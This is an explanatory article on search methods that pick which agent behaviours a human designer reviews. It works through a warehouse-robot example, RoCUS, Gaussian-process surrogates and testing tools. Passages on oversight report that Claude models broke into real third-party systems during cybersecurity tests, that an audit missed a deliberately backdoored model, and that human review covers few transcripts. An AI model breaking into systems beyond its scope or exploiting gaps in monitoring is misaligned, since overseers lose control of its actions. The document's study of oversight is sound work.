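# Search methods for choosing which agent behaviours a human designer reviews

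## Choosing which agent behaviours a designer sees

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a task, such as a robot controller, a trained game player, or a language model that can run programs and browse the web. The designer is the person who sets the agent's objective and judges whether its behaviour is acceptable. An agent can meet far more situations than anyone can test, and the designer has time to review only a fraction of the tests. Search methods use the results so far to decide what to test next and what to show the designer. The main ones are Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the highest-scoring case, and active search, which looks for as many members of a rare class as possible within a fixed number of tries.

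An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Running the policy once from a given start produces a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of observations and actions. For a language-model agent, this is a transcript of messages, commands and results. A *reward function* gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score, and training adjusts the policy to raise that score. A *behavioural specification* is a checkable description of something the agent does or should do, such as "passes within half a metre of a person". It doesn't have to be used in training.

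Designers need to look at an agent's behaviour because the reward may not match their own judgement of it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a grasping robot. Its reward might add up how near the gripper is to the object, whether the two are touching, and how high the object has risen, but the designer cares about how reliably the trained robot picks things up. In practice, designers adjust the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looks right. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that this guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment.

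### How much anyone can watch

Few public figures exist on review time, but the AI laboratory Anthropic has given some for its internal use of agents. Automated monitors check the agents' work, and researchers read part of what the monitors flag. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put this manual reading at about 50 trajectories a week. A blogger's account of the August report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same figure.

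An earlier document shows what stands behind such a number. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic described a monitor that raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries plus about 20 full transcripts. If every flag came from a separate transcript, that is one full reading per 500 flags. (The February and April reports describe different monitoring set-ups, so the step from 20 to 50 is not a trend.)

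Agents can produce far more transcripts than people can read. After Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which were reviewed by Claude rather than a person. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 75 working years.

Adding computers increases the number of test runs but not the time a designer has to review them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on a safety analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. The analysis lists several ways safeguards can weaken, including when a review requirement stays the same while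 the number of proposed code changes rises. People cope by taking shortcuts, some of them sensible. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with software agents and found that they choose efficient oversight over perfect oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the interviewers, so the sample covers only a small part of the industry.

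### Two budgets and a warehouse robot

The *test budget* is how many times the designer can run the agent. The *review budget* is how many behaviours the designer can look at. This section and later ones use an invented example.

A designer might, for example, want to know about any scenario in which a robot carrying goods down a warehouse aisle passes within half a metre of a worker who steps out from behind a rack. The simulator has ten settings each for the weight of the load, the worker's walking speed and the moment the worker steps out, which makes 1,000 possible scenarios. Each run takes about ten minutes, so the simulator can complete 50 runs overnight. The designer will watch 10 clips in the morning.

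Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 scenarios (2%) contain such a close pass, though the designer does not know this. Twelve of them occur because the robot drives fast with a light load and brakes late for workers who walk more slowly than its planner predicts. The other eight have various causes and are scattered among the remaining combinations.

Choosing the 50 runs well requires predicting what will happen in untested scenarios. A run with no close pass is still useful because it is evidence about similar scenarios. The 10 clips are chosen from runs whose outcomes are already on file, so a clip that is dull or repeats the previous one is simply a waste of a tenth of the morning. If the night's tests find 14 close passes, 12 of them cases of late braking, the designer might rank the 14 by how close the robot came and watch the top ten. All ten may show late braking, in which case the designer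 would not see the other two problems. A good search for close passes can therefore still yield a bad set of clips, and no way of picking clips can show a behaviour that none of the 50 runs contained.

Whether testing or human review is the tighter limit depends on the agent. Every test on a physical robot is expensive. A language-model agent may complete thousands of short runs in an afternoon, so nearly all the difficulty is in choosing which runs a person reads.

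Some methods have no review budget. *ROOT* (2026) searches for reward functions to produce a behaviour the user has described. It has a budget for experiments instead, and failed experiments count towards it. When that budget runs out, an automated step compares written descriptions of the trained policies and selects the policy whose description best matches the request. This saves the designer's time, but it makes the final choice depend on the quality of those descriptions.

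### Random tests and hand-picked tests

The simplest way to use the night is to run 50 scenarios drawn at random. With 20 close passes among 1,000 scenarios, 50 draws find one on average, but the chance of finding none is about 35%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the designer would need about 140 runs, or nearly three nights. If the designer also picks the 10 clips at random from the 50 runs, each close pass in those runs has only a one-in-five chance of being seen.

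Real cases can be much rarer than 2%. The break-ins Anthropic investigated occurred in seven runs, and the wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. A random sample small enough for a person to read would almost certainly have missed all seven.

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how common a behaviour is, whereas a set of clips that a search has deliberately filled with close passes gives no direct measure of frequency. Random sampling also helps check the score. When researchers at Anthropic spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to check their automated scoring, they chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches and other methods that did not depend on the models' scores. They found few important misses, which they could not have learned by reading only the transcripts that the scoring system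 ranked highest.

The usual alternative to random testing is for the designer to think up the test cases. *Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents* (2023), a summary of doctoral research on robot specifications, describes unstructured or hand-designed tests as the typical way to inspect a robot's learned behaviour. The weakness of hand-designed tests is that they cover what the designer already worries about. In the warehouse, a sensible designer would start with the heaviest load and the fastest walker, since a heavy robot stops slowly and a fast walker leaves little time. However, the dozen late-braking cases involve light loads and slow walkers.

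The break-ins followed this pattern. Anthropic admits that it did not anticipate them in its pre-release tests, because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such a test, but thinks other gaps probably remain. In a separate exercise, Anthropic audited a model it had deliberately trained to misbehave only in an unusual situation, and the audit missed the misbehaviour. Anthropic thinks its assessment may fail to detect behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the situations it covers.

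### Once round the loop

A search begins with a list of *candidates*, the items it can test or show. In the warehouse these are the 1,000 scenarios. In other problems they may be trajectories, prompts, reward functions or specifications. The search cannot find anything that is not on the list. For example, Anthropic's first scan for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out and in which the model also had internet access.

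Next the designer needs a *notability score*, a number or label for how much attention a candidate deserves. In the warehouse, the score can be based on the smallest gap between robot and worker during the run, with smaller gaps scoring higher. The simulator runs, say, ten scenarios drawn at random, and the software records a score for each.

The software has results for only ten of the 1,000 scenarios, so it fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested scenarios from those of tested ones. Predicting the 990 remaining scores takes perhaps a second, while running those scenarios would take a week of simulator time. A second rule, the *acquisition function*, uses the predictions to choose which scenario to run next. The software runs it, updates the surrogate with the result, and repeats the process until it has used all 50 runs.

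The review budget applies only after the 50 runs have finished. The software picks 10 of them for the *review set*, looking for clips that are notable and differ from one another. After watching the clips, the designer may give plain verdicts (acceptable, not acceptable) or answers that show the score was wrong. For example, the designer may not mind a pass of 0.45 metres when the robot was moving very slowly, but object strongly to one of 0.7 metres at full speed. The next night's score should then take speed into account, which will redirect the search. Mindermann and colleagues build their method around this step. They replace the designer's trial and error with a series of questions comparing reward functions, and they choose the questions whose answers would be most informative about what the designer wants.

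### Mean, uncertainty and updating

The surrogate has to supply two numbers for every untested scenario, a *mean* and an *uncertainty*. The mean is its best guess, and the uncertainty is how far off that guess is likely to be, usually expressed as a standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard deviation of the guess about two times in three.

Suppose that before any test, the surrogate predicts a gap of 1.5 metres for every warehouse scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. On a bell curve, this gives each scenario about a 2% chance of a close pass, meaning a gap under half a metre. The simulator then runs one scenario and finds a gap of 0.6 metres. A neighbouring scenario has the same load and timing but a worker who walks slightly faster. If the surrogate assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two, its prediction for the neighbour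 falls from 1.5 metres to 0.78, and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. The chance of a close pass there rises from 2% to about 17%. The prediction stays the same for a scenario with a very different load and timing, which the surrogate treats as unrelated.

Here, "updating on data" means only that each result shifts the predictions for similar cases and makes them more certain, while leaving those for dissimilar cases unchanged. The Gaussian process is the most common surrogate that works this way. The method assumes that similar scenarios have similar outcomes, and it improves on random testing only to the extent that this is true. The dozen late-braking cases are close together, so finding one by chance leads the search to the rest. Eight scattered cases with unrelated causes give the surrogate much less information, and the search may find them little better than random testing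 would.

The uncertainty matters as much as the mean when choosing the next run. Suppose a close pass is a gap of less than 0.5 metres. One scenario has a predicted gap of 0.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a predicted gap of 1.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the first scenario, 0.5 metres is three standard deviations below the prediction, so the chance of a close pass is roughly one in 700. In the second, it is about one in nine. An acquisition function that used only the mean would wrongly choose the first scenario because its predicted gap is smaller.

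People search in a somewhat similar way without doing any calculations. They remember the results of earlier attempts, form a rough idea of the pattern and try something promising. *Learning an Optimization Algorithm through Human Design Iterations* (2016) models human problem-solvers as if they were running Bayesian optimisation, with a Gaussian process representing how people learn the relationship between inputs and results. The paper claims only that the algorithm can mimic successful human searches, not that people actually use this mechanism.

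### Where the methods come from

Work on this subject comes from several fields. Roboticists and software testers use search to find failures, experimental designers use it to choose which experiment to run, and people who evaluate language models have begun to use it to choose prompts. Researchers on human-computer interaction have included a person in the search loop for years. One method they use is Bayesian optimisation, a general tool for functions that are unknown or take a lot of resources to evaluate. *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (2022) lists studies that used it to set the look of animations from users' preferences, to adjust fonts for reading speed, and to tune game rules for engagement.

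Most of this work tests only one part of the loop. A paper may show that its search finds more failures per run than random testing does, without involving a designer, or it may show people a fixed set of examples and measure what they learn. Few studies let real designers use a search and respond to what it finds, then check whether the resulting agent is better. The 2022 paper on interaction techniques said that the field lacked a clear understanding of how designers experience this kind of search and how it affects them. A year later, *Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents* included a Bayesian method for finding informative examples of robot behaviour and a separate study of how to present such examples to people. It listed as an open question how to combine these parts so that people could use them to write better specifications over repeated rounds.

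## What is searched, and what counts as notable

The designer has to choose the list of candidates and the notability score before seeing any results, and both choices limit what the search can find.

### What goes on the list

In the warehouse, a candidate is a set of *scenario parameters*, and each test is a ten-minute run in the simulator. On a real robot, a test takes longer and may break something. The designer sees a clip and the settings that produced it, and can change one setting and rerun the scenario to see whether the behaviour persists.

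A candidate can also be a *trajectory* the agent has already produced. Scoring a recorded run takes a fraction of a second, since the agent does not have to run again. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) collected statistics over 4,000 games of the video game Frogger, and their software then cut clips of about five seconds from the last 2,000. This kind of search is limited to recorded trajectories. A new trajectory cannot be specified directly, because the agent chooses its own actions, so the search would have to set the starting conditions and run the agent.

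Some searches look for a statement instead of a run. A *temporal-logic formula* is a precise statement about what happens over time, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A designer might write one with blanks, such as "whenever a worker is within *d* metres, the robot drives slower than *v*", and have software look for values of *d* and *v* that fit the agent's behaviour. Checking a formula against 50 recorded runs takes very little computation. Reading the completed statement is also quicker than watching clips, but a formula that holds for all 50 runs may not hold for other runs.

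The candidates that take the longest to test are *reward weights*, the numbers that set how much each part of a reward function counts. To test a set of weights, the designer has to train a new policy with them, perhaps for hours or days, and then watch how it behaves. For a language-model agent, the candidates may be prompts, and each test is one conversation or task.

### How close a run came to breaking a rule

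The most obvious kind of notable behaviour is a broken rule. A pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance, though, because nearly every run passes, and a robot that missed a worker by 0.51 metres gets the same result as one that missed by three metres. The *robustness value* instead measures the margin by which a run kept or broke the rule. It is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if the run broke it.

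For the rule "always stay 0.5 metres from people", the calculation is

robustness value = smallest distance during the run − 0.5

Suppose the simulator logs the distance once a second. In a safe run the readings are 2.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 metres, so the robustness value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In an unsafe run they are 2.4, 1.1, 0.35 and 0.8 metres, so the value is 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15. A search for violations looks for the lowest value, and a run with a value of 0.05 is a sign that a violation may be near.

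"Always" becomes a minimum over time because one bad moment is enough to break the rule. "Eventually" becomes a maximum, so for "eventually comes within 0.2 metres of the packing station", the software subtracts the distance from 0.2 at every moment and keeps the largest result. If a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness value is the smaller of the two conditions' values.

Taking the minimum discards information, such as how long a violation lasted. A robot that briefly passes a worker at 0.35 metres gets the same score, −0.15, as one that follows a worker at that distance for a full minute. Rules that combine metres with metres per second need rescaling, or the condition with the smaller numbers will tend to decide the result. Any fault in the rule also affects the robustness value. A very slow pass at 0.45 metres would still be scored as a violation, even though the designer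 didn't mind it.

### RoCUS: asking for a behaviour

Designers often want to know about agent behaviour that breaks no rule. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) distinguish intentional behaviours, which a robot's objective covers, from emergent ones, which it leaves out. For example, a robot arm trained only to get close to its target may move smoothly towards some targets and jerkily towards others. Their method, RoCUS (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling), lets a user name a behaviour of either kind and finds situations that bring it out and are also likely to occur.

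The user supplies a *prior*, which is a probability for each task the robot might face, and a *behaviour function*, which turns a trajectory into a number. The number might measure the path's length, its jerkiness, its average clearance from obstacles, or how easily an onlooker could guess where the robot is heading.

In *matching mode* the user also gives a target value, such as a commute of exactly one hour. Hardly any task will hit the target exactly, so RoCUS gives partial credit for near misses:

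weight of a task = prior probability × exp(−(behaviour − target)² / 2σ²)

The width σ sets how close a run must be to the target to count as near. Users set it indirectly by choosing a fraction α, and the software then sets σ so that this fraction of ordinary runs falls within √3 σ of the target. With α at 5%, the samples represent roughly the 5% of runs closest to the target, whether the behaviour is measured in metres or centimetres.

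In *maximal mode* the user wants as much of the behaviour as possible. The software calculates how many standard deviations each run is above the average, converts that to a score between 0 and 1, and sets the target at 1. An average run scores 0.5, a run two standard deviations above average scores 0.88, and a run four above scores 0.98. Past a certain point, more extreme behaviour therefore adds hardly any weight to a task.

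RoCUS draws the samples with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard procedure. It starts from a random task, runs the controller and computes the task's weight. It then changes the task slightly, such as by moving an obstacle, and runs the controller again. If the new weight is higher, the sampler moves to the new task. If it is lower, the sampler moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, and otherwise it stays and counts the old task again. (A correction applies when a change is more likely to be proposed than its reverse.) Over many steps, tasks appear in proportion to their weights.

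Suppose the warehouse designer asks for passes at exactly 0.5 metres, with σ at 0.1. The current scenario gives a gap of 0.8 metres. The proposed one gives 0.7 metres but is only half as common in the real warehouse. The bell-curve part of the weight is 0.011 for the current scenario and 0.135 for the proposed one. Even after its weight is halved for being less common, the proposed scenario has about six times the weight of the current one, so the sampler moves to it. The sampler would accept the reverse move about one time in six.

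### What RoCUS revealed about the robots

Zhou and colleagues first studied a simulated point robot crossing an arena full of obstacles. They compared three controllers: a neural network trained to copy example paths, a formula that bends the robot's course around each obstacle, and a planner that grows a random tree of paths until one reaches the goal. They searched for runs that stayed as close as possible to a straight line. The average deviation fell from 0.256 in ordinary runs to 0.084 in the sampled runs for the formula controller, but only from 0.378 to 0.301 for the neural network.

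The network's samples mostly passed to the left of the obstacles. Restarting the sampler many times gave the same result, and nothing in the network's design favours one side, so the researchers attribute the bias to chance in the training data or the training itself. The network also drove very close to obstacles. The researchers traced this to the example paths, which a smoothing step had pulled tight around the corners.

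The other test used a seven-jointed arm, mounted on the side of a table, that had to reach under a T-shaped divider to targets on the left or right. The formula controller reached its target in fewer than 15% of attempts, so the researchers searched for its successes instead of its failures. All of them were at targets on the left. On the right, the forearm or elbow could catch on the divider because the formula steered only the hand. The researchers increased the clearance around the divider to 20 centimetres. The success rate then rose sharply, and the arm could reach targets on both sides.

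This repair is good evidence that a well-chosen set of runs can lead to a fix. But the people who read the samples and made the repair had also invented the method and knew the controllers well. The paper includes no test with outside designers.

### Drawing samples instead of finding the maximum

RoCUS samples from a weighted distribution that statisticians call a *posterior*, because it combines a prior with how well each task fits the request. Zhou and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that swerves violently for a farm animal and less for a pedestrian. A search for the most violent swerve returns the farm animal, and running more tests only makes that result more certain.

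Suppose, with invented numbers, that farm animals appear on one drive in 10,000 and pedestrians step out on one drive in 100, and that the swerve for a pedestrian is milder and gets 60% of the credit given to the swerve for a farm animal. A posterior sampler will draw the pedestrian about 60 times for every farm animal. This is more useful if the car will only drive in New York, but a search for the maximum is better for a designer worried about a rare disaster.

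The researchers compared RoCUS with running many random tasks and keeping the most extreme results. The kept runs weren't extreme enough to show any pattern when there were too few tasks, and they clustered around the single most extreme case when there were too many. Those clustered runs missed the pattern of obstacles at each end of the formula controller's path, which arises because the controller keeps deflecting the robot after it has passed an obstacle. The comparison supports the claim that sampling preserves variety. It provides less evidence that sampling favours common situations, because both experiments used uniform priors, so "likely" meant little more than "allowed".

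Sampling also uses a lot of runs. Each question took 10,000 steps, of which the first 5,000 were only a warm-up. This took one to three hours, or about a third of a second to a second per step. At ten minutes a run, 10,000 runs would take 69 days, compared with a week for running every warehouse scenario. RoCUS has no surrogate model to reduce the number of runs, so it suits fast simulators.

The 5,000 remaining samples are still too many for anyone to watch, so Zhou and colleagues overlaid the paths and mapped where obstacles were denser than usual. This works for a dot crossing an arena, but it is hard to see how to overlay 5,000 transcripts.

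RoCUS grew out of *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a method for image classifiers that was developed earlier but published later. The user names a confidence level, such as an even split between "corgi" and "bread", and the sampler looks for realistic images that produce it. Bayes-TrEx relaxes the target in the same way as RoCUS, except that the user has to set σ by hand.

One sampled scene contained only cubes and cylinders, yet the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained a sphere. When the researchers removed a small red cylinder, the confidence dropped to 0.1%. The ordinary test images included few such confident mistakes, and most of those were mislabelled images. Sometimes the sampler found nothing, for example when the researchers searched for a handwritten digit that the classifier would rate as equally likely to be 0 or 7. The user cannot tell from an empty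 result whether the behaviour doesn't exist or the sampler never reached it.

### Surprise and novelty

All these scores require the designer to know what to ask for. Surprise requires only a prediction to compare behaviour against, and novelty only a record of earlier finds. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, illustrate the difference with a card game in which a player guesses the next card. If every card so far has been different, another new card is highly novel but not surprising, while a repeated card is less novel but more surprising.

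In an experiment with simulated robots in a maze, a robot's surprise score is the average distance between where it finished and the nearest points where the software predicted robots would finish. The software makes these predictions by extending the trend of the previous two generations in a straight line. If a group of robots finished 10 metres along a corridor and the next generation finished at 12, the prediction is 14. A robot that finishes at 14 has gone further than any before it, so it is novel, but its surprise score is zero. One that finishes back at 10 scores 4.

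In 100 attempts at one of the harder mazes, breeding from the most surprising robots produced one that reached the goal 99 times. Breeding from the most novel robots succeeded 85 times, and breeding from those nearest the goal never did. A version that used no prediction, and instead measured distance from the current generation's actual positions, succeeded 88 times. Selecting for surprise evidently pushes a search into unusual places. But the experiment only tested maze solving, and no one checked whether a person learns more from surprising robots.

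*Curiosity-Driven Optimization*, by Schaul, Sun and colleagues, defines a result as interesting to the extent that it improves a model's predictions. Random noise is not interesting under this definition, even though it never matches the forecast, because the model can't learn anything from it. Results also become less interesting as the model learns from similar ones, so the tenth late-braking run would score far below the first. The paper warns that the most informative tests are not necessarily the ones with the best results. If the model is already certain that the robot will pass within 0.2 metres of a worker, running that scenario teaches it almost nothing, but the designer still needs to see it.

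### Important decisions and uncertain ones

Another group of scores uses the agent's own estimates and choices. Many trained agents keep *Q-values*, estimates of the total future reward that each available action will bring. A decision is *important* if these values differ widely, for example if the robot estimates 90 for braking and −200 for driving on. In an empty aisle, the values might be 88 and 85, so the decision would be unimportant. The HIGHLIGHTS system picks clips by how much the values differ. A dangerous moment will therefore score low if the agent wrongly rates both actions the same.

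Sequeira and Gervasio thought importance alone was too narrow and added several *interestingness elements*. Their software picks out situations the agent met very often or very rarely, and situations where it acted consistently or inconsistently. It also finds high points, where the agent's estimate of future reward is at least as high as in any situation that can come next, and low points, where the estimate is at least as low. Finally, it finds the most likely route from a low point to a high point, which shows how the agent recovers from a bad situation.

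They measure inconsistency by how evenly the agent spreads its choices. For probabilities *p* over *N* actions,

evenness = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *N*

An agent with four possible actions scores 0 if it always takes the same one and 1 if it uses all four equally. A split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives 0.68.

In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) score whole trajectories by diversity and certainty together. Their method, REACT, which they first presented in 2024, searches over an agent's starting positions without changing its policy. It keeps a set of ten positions. In each round, it alters and combines them to make new ones, then retains the ten with the best scores. It usually runs for 40 rounds.

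Each trajectory gets three measurements. *Global diversity* is its distance from the nearest other trajectory in the set, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. *Local diversity* is the share of all positions it visits, and *certainty* is the average probability the policy gave to the actions in the trajectory. The total score is global diversity plus the smallest combined difference in local diversity and certainty between the trajectory and any other.

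Suppose the most similar run covers 10% of the positions with a certainty of 0.9, and a new run covers 13% with a certainty of 0.5. The difference between them is √(0.03² + 0.4²), or about 0.40. If the new run's global diversity is 0.2, its score is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. A confident run among hesitant ones would score just as high, because the score depends on how much a run differs from the others, not on hesitation itself.

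The 2025 article tests the score on several agents. It rates each set of ten runs by a "fidelity" number, which rises as the runs' total rewards spread further from their average. On a small empty grid, REACT reached about 0.75, compared with 0.35 for random starting positions. With a robot arm early in training, it reached 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random positions. With a fully trained arm, REACT did no better than random, because the arm behaved much the same from every starting position.

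The evidence for combining the three measurements is mixed. The full score did better than global diversity alone on a grid with holes, but slightly worse on the empty grid and worse on the early arm. Altmann and colleagues offer the method partly as a way to rely less on human evaluators, and their reported results are based on computed measures and plots. A wide spread of rewards may help a designer understand an agent, but this would need to be tested with people.

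### Same agent, different impressions

Sequeira and Gervasio did run such a test, using Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a road and then over floating logs to lily pads. They trained one agent with well-tuned settings. A second could see so far that it noticed distant cars and hesitated. For a third, they raised the penalty for dying in the river from 200 points to 10,000, and it learned never to jump onto a log.

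The researchers recruited 82 people and kept the answers of 77. Each person saw clips chosen by six of eleven methods and said where each agent needed more practice. The researchers compared these answers with where the agents had lost lives. The table gives the mismatch for four of the eleven methods, on a scale from 0 (the answers match the record of lost lives) to 1 (no resemblance).

| Clips shown | Well-tuned agent | Long-sighted agent | Water-fearing agent |
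|---|---|---|---|
| High points | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Low points | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

People who watched the long-sighted agent's low points judged its weaknesses almost correctly, while those who watched its rare situations got them badly wrong. The reverse was true for the well-tuned agent, so a designer who doesn't yet know what kind of agent they have can't tell which score to trust. The mix of common and rare situations was the best choice, or very close to it, for all three agents on this question. But on a separate question about where the agents spent their time, it did poorly for the water-fearing agent, with a mismatch of 0.50.

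The comparison is also incomplete, because the record of where agents needed practice left out lives lost by running out of moves. This was the long-sighted agent's most common way of failing, accounting for 3,027 of its 4,326 lives, or 70%.

The same thing happens in a search when the score doesn't measure a behaviour. In the maze experiments, Gravina and colleagues described each robot only by its final position, so a robot that scraped along every wall counted as identical to one that drove cleanly to the same spot. In the warehouse, the robot might wait for an aisle to clear by parking across a fire exit. If the nearest worker stays three metres away, the robustness value is 2.5, which counts as safe, and the clip goes to the bottom of the list. The designer would see it only by luck, in a random sample or in a clip chosen for some other reason. A novelty score could detect the behaviour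 if the software recorded where the robot parks, but someone would first have to think of recording that.

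## Predicting untested behaviours with a surrogate model

In the warehouse example, the surrogate assumed a correlation of 0.8 between two neighbouring scenarios, so the result of one shifted the prediction for the other. In a Gaussian process, this correlation comes from a formula that someone picks in advance, and a different formula can lead the search to different scenarios.

### How a Gaussian process predicts

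The formula is the *kernel*. It takes two candidates and returns a number for how closely related their scores should be, which is why *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning* (2019) describes it as a similarity measure. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores before any test, and ℓ is the *length scale*, which sets how far apart two candidates can be before their scores stop being related. Suppose σ² is 1 and one step in the worker's walking speed is a distance of 1. With a length scale of 1.5, the correlation between the scores of two scenarios is 0.80 if they are one step apart, 0.41 if they are two steps apart and 0.14 if they are three.

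With several inputs, the software adds up the squared differences and can give each input its own length scale. *NUBO* (2023), which describes a software package for Bayesian optimisation, notes that fitting the model then produces large length scales for inputs that don't matter. If the moment when the worker steps out had no effect on the gap, its length scale would grow until the model treated scenarios that differed only in timing as nearly identical.

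To predict the score of an untested candidate, the software computes its kernel value with each tested candidate and puts these in a list, **k**. It also computes the kernel values among the tested candidates themselves and puts these in a table, K. From the two it works out a weight for each test, and the weights give the prediction:

w = K⁻¹**k**

posterior mean = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

posterior variance = σ² − (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …)

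The y values are the observed scores. These formulas assume a prior mean of zero and no noise, so rerunning a scenario gives exactly the same score. The lecture notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* cover this case. Inverting K corrects for overlap between tests: two tests in almost the same place carry nearly the same information, so they roughly share the weight that either would get alone. For noisy runs, *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) gives a version that adds a fixed noise variance to each diagonal entry of K, so the predictions no longer pass exactly through the observed scores.

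For a given kernel, the variance depends only on where the tests were, not on the observed scores. A result very different from the prediction therefore reduces the uncertainty as much as a result that matched it, unless the software also changes the kernel settings.

### The same two tests under two length scales

In this example, the surrogate model has a single input x, a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and no noise. The agent scored 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 2, and the software has to predict its score at x = −1.

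With a length scale of 1, the kernel values between x = −1 and the two tests are 0.607 and 0.011, and the value between the tests is 0.135. The weights have to satisfy two equations:

w₁ + 0.135w₂ = 0.607

0.135w₁ + w₂ = 0.011

The solution is w₁ = 0.616 and w₂ = −0.072. The predicted mean is 0.616 × 1 − 0.072 × 0, or about 0.62. The variance is 1 − (0.616 × 0.607 − 0.072 × 0.011) = 0.627, so the standard deviation is 0.79.

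With a length scale of 3, the same three kernel values rise to 0.946, 0.607 and 0.801. The weights become 1.283 and −0.421, and the prediction is 1.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20. This prediction is higher than either score the agent got. At this length scale the scores have to change gradually, so a drop from 1 to 0 between the two tests implies that they were already falling from a higher value before x = 0.

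Suppose the designer wants a score above 2 and can run only one more test, at either x = −1 or x = −3. With the shorter length scale, the chance of such a score is about 4% at −1 and 2% at −3, so the search should test −1. With the longer one, the chance is roughly one in 4,500 at −1 and about 10% at −3, so the search should test −3. The agent and the test results are the same in both cases, so the choice differs only because of the assumption about smoothness.

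The prior mean has a similar effect. Changing it from 0 to 1 in the first version raises the prediction at x = −1 from 0.62 to 1.07. *What do you Mean?* (2020) illustrates this with three Gaussian processes that share the same data and kernel settings. Their prior means are the smallest, average and largest scores seen so far, and the resulting models differ.

Software usually sets the length scale automatically, choosing the value that makes the observed results most probable. This probability is called the *marginal likelihood*. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Inference* explains that it combines a term for how well the model fits with one for how complicated the model is, so the software doesn't automatically prefer the wiggliest curve that passes through every point. But the method needs enough data to distinguish between length scales. The two results above are only about 1.5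 times as probable under a length scale of 1 as under a length scale of 3, which is too small a difference to choose between them. A warehouse search that starts with ten random runs and has to fit three length scales has much the same problem.

The shape of the kernel is another assumption. The usual alternative to the squared-exponential is the Matérn family, which allows rougher curves and includes the squared-exponential as its smoothest limiting case.

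### Random forests for mixed settings

Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, a tutorial on using these methods in the laboratory, that the surrogate has to suit the problem. A Gaussian process suits the warehouse search as described so far, which has three numerical inputs and only 50 runs. It would suit it less well if the designer added the type of floor, the model of the robot's camera and whether the lights are on. There is no natural distance between wet concrete and rubber matting, for example, so a kernel that relies on distance would be a poor guide to how similarly the robot behaves on them.

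A *random forest* doesn't need distances between scenarios. Each of its many decision trees sorts scenarios into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the load is above 40 kilograms or the floor is wet. The tree then predicts that a scenario will get the average score of the tested scenarios in its group. The software trains each tree on a random part of the results, picks at random which inputs its questions can use, and averages the trees' predictions. How much the trees disagree can serve as a rough measure of uncertainty.

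In *Practical Design Space Exploration*, Nardi, Koeplinger and Olukotun (2018) chose forests for HyperMapper 2.0, a tool for tuning computer systems. They consider Gaussian processes less appealing for these systems because performance often jumps abruptly from one setting to the next and many of the settings are categories. They also value being able to see how a forest reaches its predictions. HyperMapper uses a second forest to predict whether a design is feasible. A warehouse designer could do the same to avoid wasting runs on combinations the simulator rejects.

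A forest predicts by averaging the scores of tested behaviours, so its predictions always stay within the range of those scores. With results of 1 and 0, it could not return the 1.28 that the Gaussian process gave. This prevents wild extrapolation, but it also means the forest cannot predict that scores will keep rising beyond the tested region. Active search often uses an even simpler model, which bases its prediction on a candidate's nearest tested neighbours.

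### Learning from the agent's training failures

An agent trained in simulation fails many times during training. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses these failures as data, which needs no extra simulation to collect. Its tool, Indago, trains a small neural network on the training log to predict, from the starting configuration of an episode (such as where the other cars are parked), whether the agent will fail. Indago discards the earliest part of the log, because the agent fails at almost everything early in training. It then searches for configurations with a high predicted chance of failure and runs the agent only on those.

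The researchers tested Indago on a car that has to park in a given space, a two-legged robot that has to walk without falling (Humanoid), and a self-driving car on a generated track. Each method proposed 100 configurations, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The table gives the average number of failures.

| How the configurations were chosen | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
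| At random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-ranked from a large random pool | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from training failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
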